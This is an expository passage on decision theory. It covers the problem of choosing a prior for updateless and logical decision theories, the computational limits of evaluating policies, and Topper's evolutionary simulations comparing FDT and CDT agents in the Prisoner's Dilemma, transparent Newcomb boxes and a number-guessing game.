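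Defenders of updateless theories also use this approach to reply to people who think the theories merely answer different questions. Those people would tell the hitchhiker in the desert to be someone who pays, then tell her in the city that paying is irrational. The defenders object that an agent is more than a series of separate moments. They argue that the decisions of a well-functioning agent serve shared purposes, much as the parts of an animal's body do, so good advice should not set one decision against another.

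This is a reasonable objection to treating acts and policies as unrelated subjects, but it doesn't show that the shared purpose has to be the highest average value under the prior. One could say that an agent is in conflict with herself only if some other procedure would be better from every one of her decision points. By this standard, the hitchhiker who refuses to pay is not in conflict with herself. In the desert she would gain from a policy of paying, but in the city she knows she is safe and would lose $1,000. The defenders accept that an agent might reasonably care only about how the coin landed, and so refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. They suggest that a theory of shared purpose could, as in geometric UDT, permit anything from full updating to none.

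### Where the prior comes from

The same defenders concede that updateless theories have a drawback. Each calibrated problem has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them. The procedure has to evaluate policies by a prior, and an agent's current beliefs and options are not enough to infer what her prior was.

Suppose two agents face counterfactual mugging. Both know that the coin has landed tails, and both can hand over $100 or refuse. One of them had thought the coin was fair, so for her a policy of paying was worth $4,950. The other had been 99.5% sure that it would land tails. For him, paying was worth

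0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50

Under an updateless theory, she should pay and he should refuse, even though they now agree about everything that bears on the choice. CDT and EDT each recommend the same action to both agents, regardless of what the agents used to believe.

This drawback is minor for the mathematical agents that theorists often study, because their definitions include a prior. It is more serious for humans, who never had a complete set of starting beliefs, and for any agent who acquires new concepts, since her first beliefs could not have assigned probabilities to things she could not yet describe. Open-minded updatelessness would help by letting her revise the prior, but it would also weaken her commitments.

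Mathematical facts raise a further difficulty. Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth decimal digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, the mugger asks for $100. If it is even, the mugger gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd. The agent should pay if her prior left the digit open, but she should refuse if her prior already contained all of mathematics, because she was then always certain that the digit was odd.

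For LDT to work as its supporters hope, the agent apparently has to begin without knowing some mathematics, though no accepted rule determines how much. If she knew every digit of π from the start, as one might expect of an ideal agent, she would also know the output of her own algorithm. She would then have to suppose something she had always known to be false whenever she compared two options.

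Standard probability theory cannot describe this ignorance, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, in which a reasoner could know a program's code and the laws of logic but not the program's output. In 2015 they knew of no satisfactory one. A later method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. It goes a long way towards answering Schwarz's worry about agents who are certain of some statements but unsure of what they imply. However, it has so far yielded something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to logical counterfactuals. It can estimate what an agent would learn by discovering her own output, but an agent using LDT needs to know what would depend on that output.

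### What a real agent would have to work out

Even with a prior, an agent could not examine every policy. Suppose she might observe any combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and must then choose between two acts. A policy assigns one of the two acts to each of the 1,048,576 possible observations, so there are 2^1,048,576 policies, a number with more than 315,000 digits. An agent who follows CDT compares only two acts, because she starts from the observation she has made.

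In most situations, an LDT agent can take the same shortcut. If nobody predicts her or reasons as she does, her responses to different observations do not affect one another, and she can choose each one when she needs it. If somebody predicts her, she needs to consider only the observations that the predictor takes into account. The hitchhiker only has to decide whether she would pay on reaching the city. The search becomes unmanageable only when other people's predictions link many of her possible responses. The agent first has to find out which responses are linked.

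She must also know what her options are, which the formulas for LDT and CDT both take as given. Soares and Fallenstein mention a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that generated a regular signal. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. No one listing the circuit's possible behaviours would have thought to include this.

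The greatest practical obstacle for an agent using LDT is that she needs a model of who depends on her output. Sceptics say that theories of action have inspired game-playing programs and robots, but they know of no practical application of a theory of policy. They expect this to continue because logical links are easy to identify between exact copies of a simple program but probably weaken quickly between complicated systems that have learned different things. If so, the problems in which LDT outperforms CDT may be rare.

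A criterion can still guide people who cannot calculate with it. Someone might conclude from LDT that she should keep her promises whenever others can read her intentions fairly well, and then follow that rule without considering logical counterfactuals. This does little to favour LDT, though, since a causal decision theorist has her own reasons to adopt the same habit.

### An evolutionary contest

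A programmer can build the missing information into a simulated agent. Topper (2020) did this in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* to test how FDT fares in a population where successful types spread. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of three types: agents who always cooperate, agents who always defect (standing in for CDT), and agents who follow FDT.

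Before each game, a player receives a signal that correctly identifies the opponent's type 90% of the time. An FDT agent knows how common each type is, how reliable the signal is, and that another FDT agent who receives the same signal will make the same move. With these payoffs, she cooperates if the signal identifies her opponent as an FDT agent and defects otherwise. Topper calculates that in the first generation an FDT agent averages 6.8, a defector 6.1 and an unconditional cooperator 3.1.

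After every 100 games, 1% of the agents reproduce, with higher earners more likely to do so, and 1% die, with lower earners more at risk. Another 0.1% switch to a random type. FDT came to dominate the population when the signal was right about 65% of the time or more. At 60% or below, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved like defectors and did equally well.

FDT also took over when CDT agents began as about nine-tenths of the population, but only with mutation. Topper reports that the FDT agents began cooperating with each other only when the two types were about equally common. Until then they defected and had no advantage. When he turned mutation off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

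The Prisoner's Dilemma result depends on agents being able to recognize their own kind, as with Gauthier's constrained maximizers. A program with the fixed rule "cooperate with anyone who appears to be my type" would have done just as well as FDT in the first generation, without reasoning about its own output. Oddly, even when everyone follows FDT and knows it, an FDT agent that receives a wrong signal still defects, so the average payoff is 6.7 instead of 7. Topper acknowledges this and attributes it to his simple design, in which agents coordinate by signal and not by what they believe.

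His second contest uses the transparent boxes, with $10,000 as the large prize and $1,000 as the small one. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so an agent who follows FDT averages $9,910 and one who follows CDT averages $1,100. FDT quickly took over, even when every agent started out following CDT and mutation had to introduce the first FDT agents. With other prizes and a predictor who is right with probability *p*, leaving the small prize is the better policy when

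small prize ÷ large prize < 2 − 1/*p*

For example, if the predictor is right 75% of the time, the small prize must be less than two-thirds of the large one. Topper ran six trials with random prizes and random accuracies above 50%. FDT soon dominated three of them.

Topper hoped that such results would settle the matter better than philosophical argument. But the simulated agents reproduce according to their average earnings over many encounters with the predictor, and the ex ante optimal policy is the one that maximizes this average. A causal decision theorist would therefore have predicted the same winner without changing her view of which act is rational.

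In the third contest, every agent guesses a number from 0 to 100, trying to get closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Some agents guess at random. The FDT agents assume that all other FDT agents will guess the same number they do. The CDT agents predict what the random and FDT agents will guess, but leave other CDT agents out of their estimate. With equal numbers of each type, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average.

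FDT's advantage here comes from Topper's choice of forecasting method for the CDT agents, which he admits is "perhaps rather shallow". A CDT agent treats the other guesses as unaffected by her own, but she need not ignore them. In a population of thousands, her own guess hardly changes the average, so a CDT agent who forecast the others correctly would also guess about 21.05. Even with this handicap, the CDT agents survived. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT because both types guessed zero once the random guessers had nearly died out. When Topper removed the random guessers and mutation, the two types were evenly matched.
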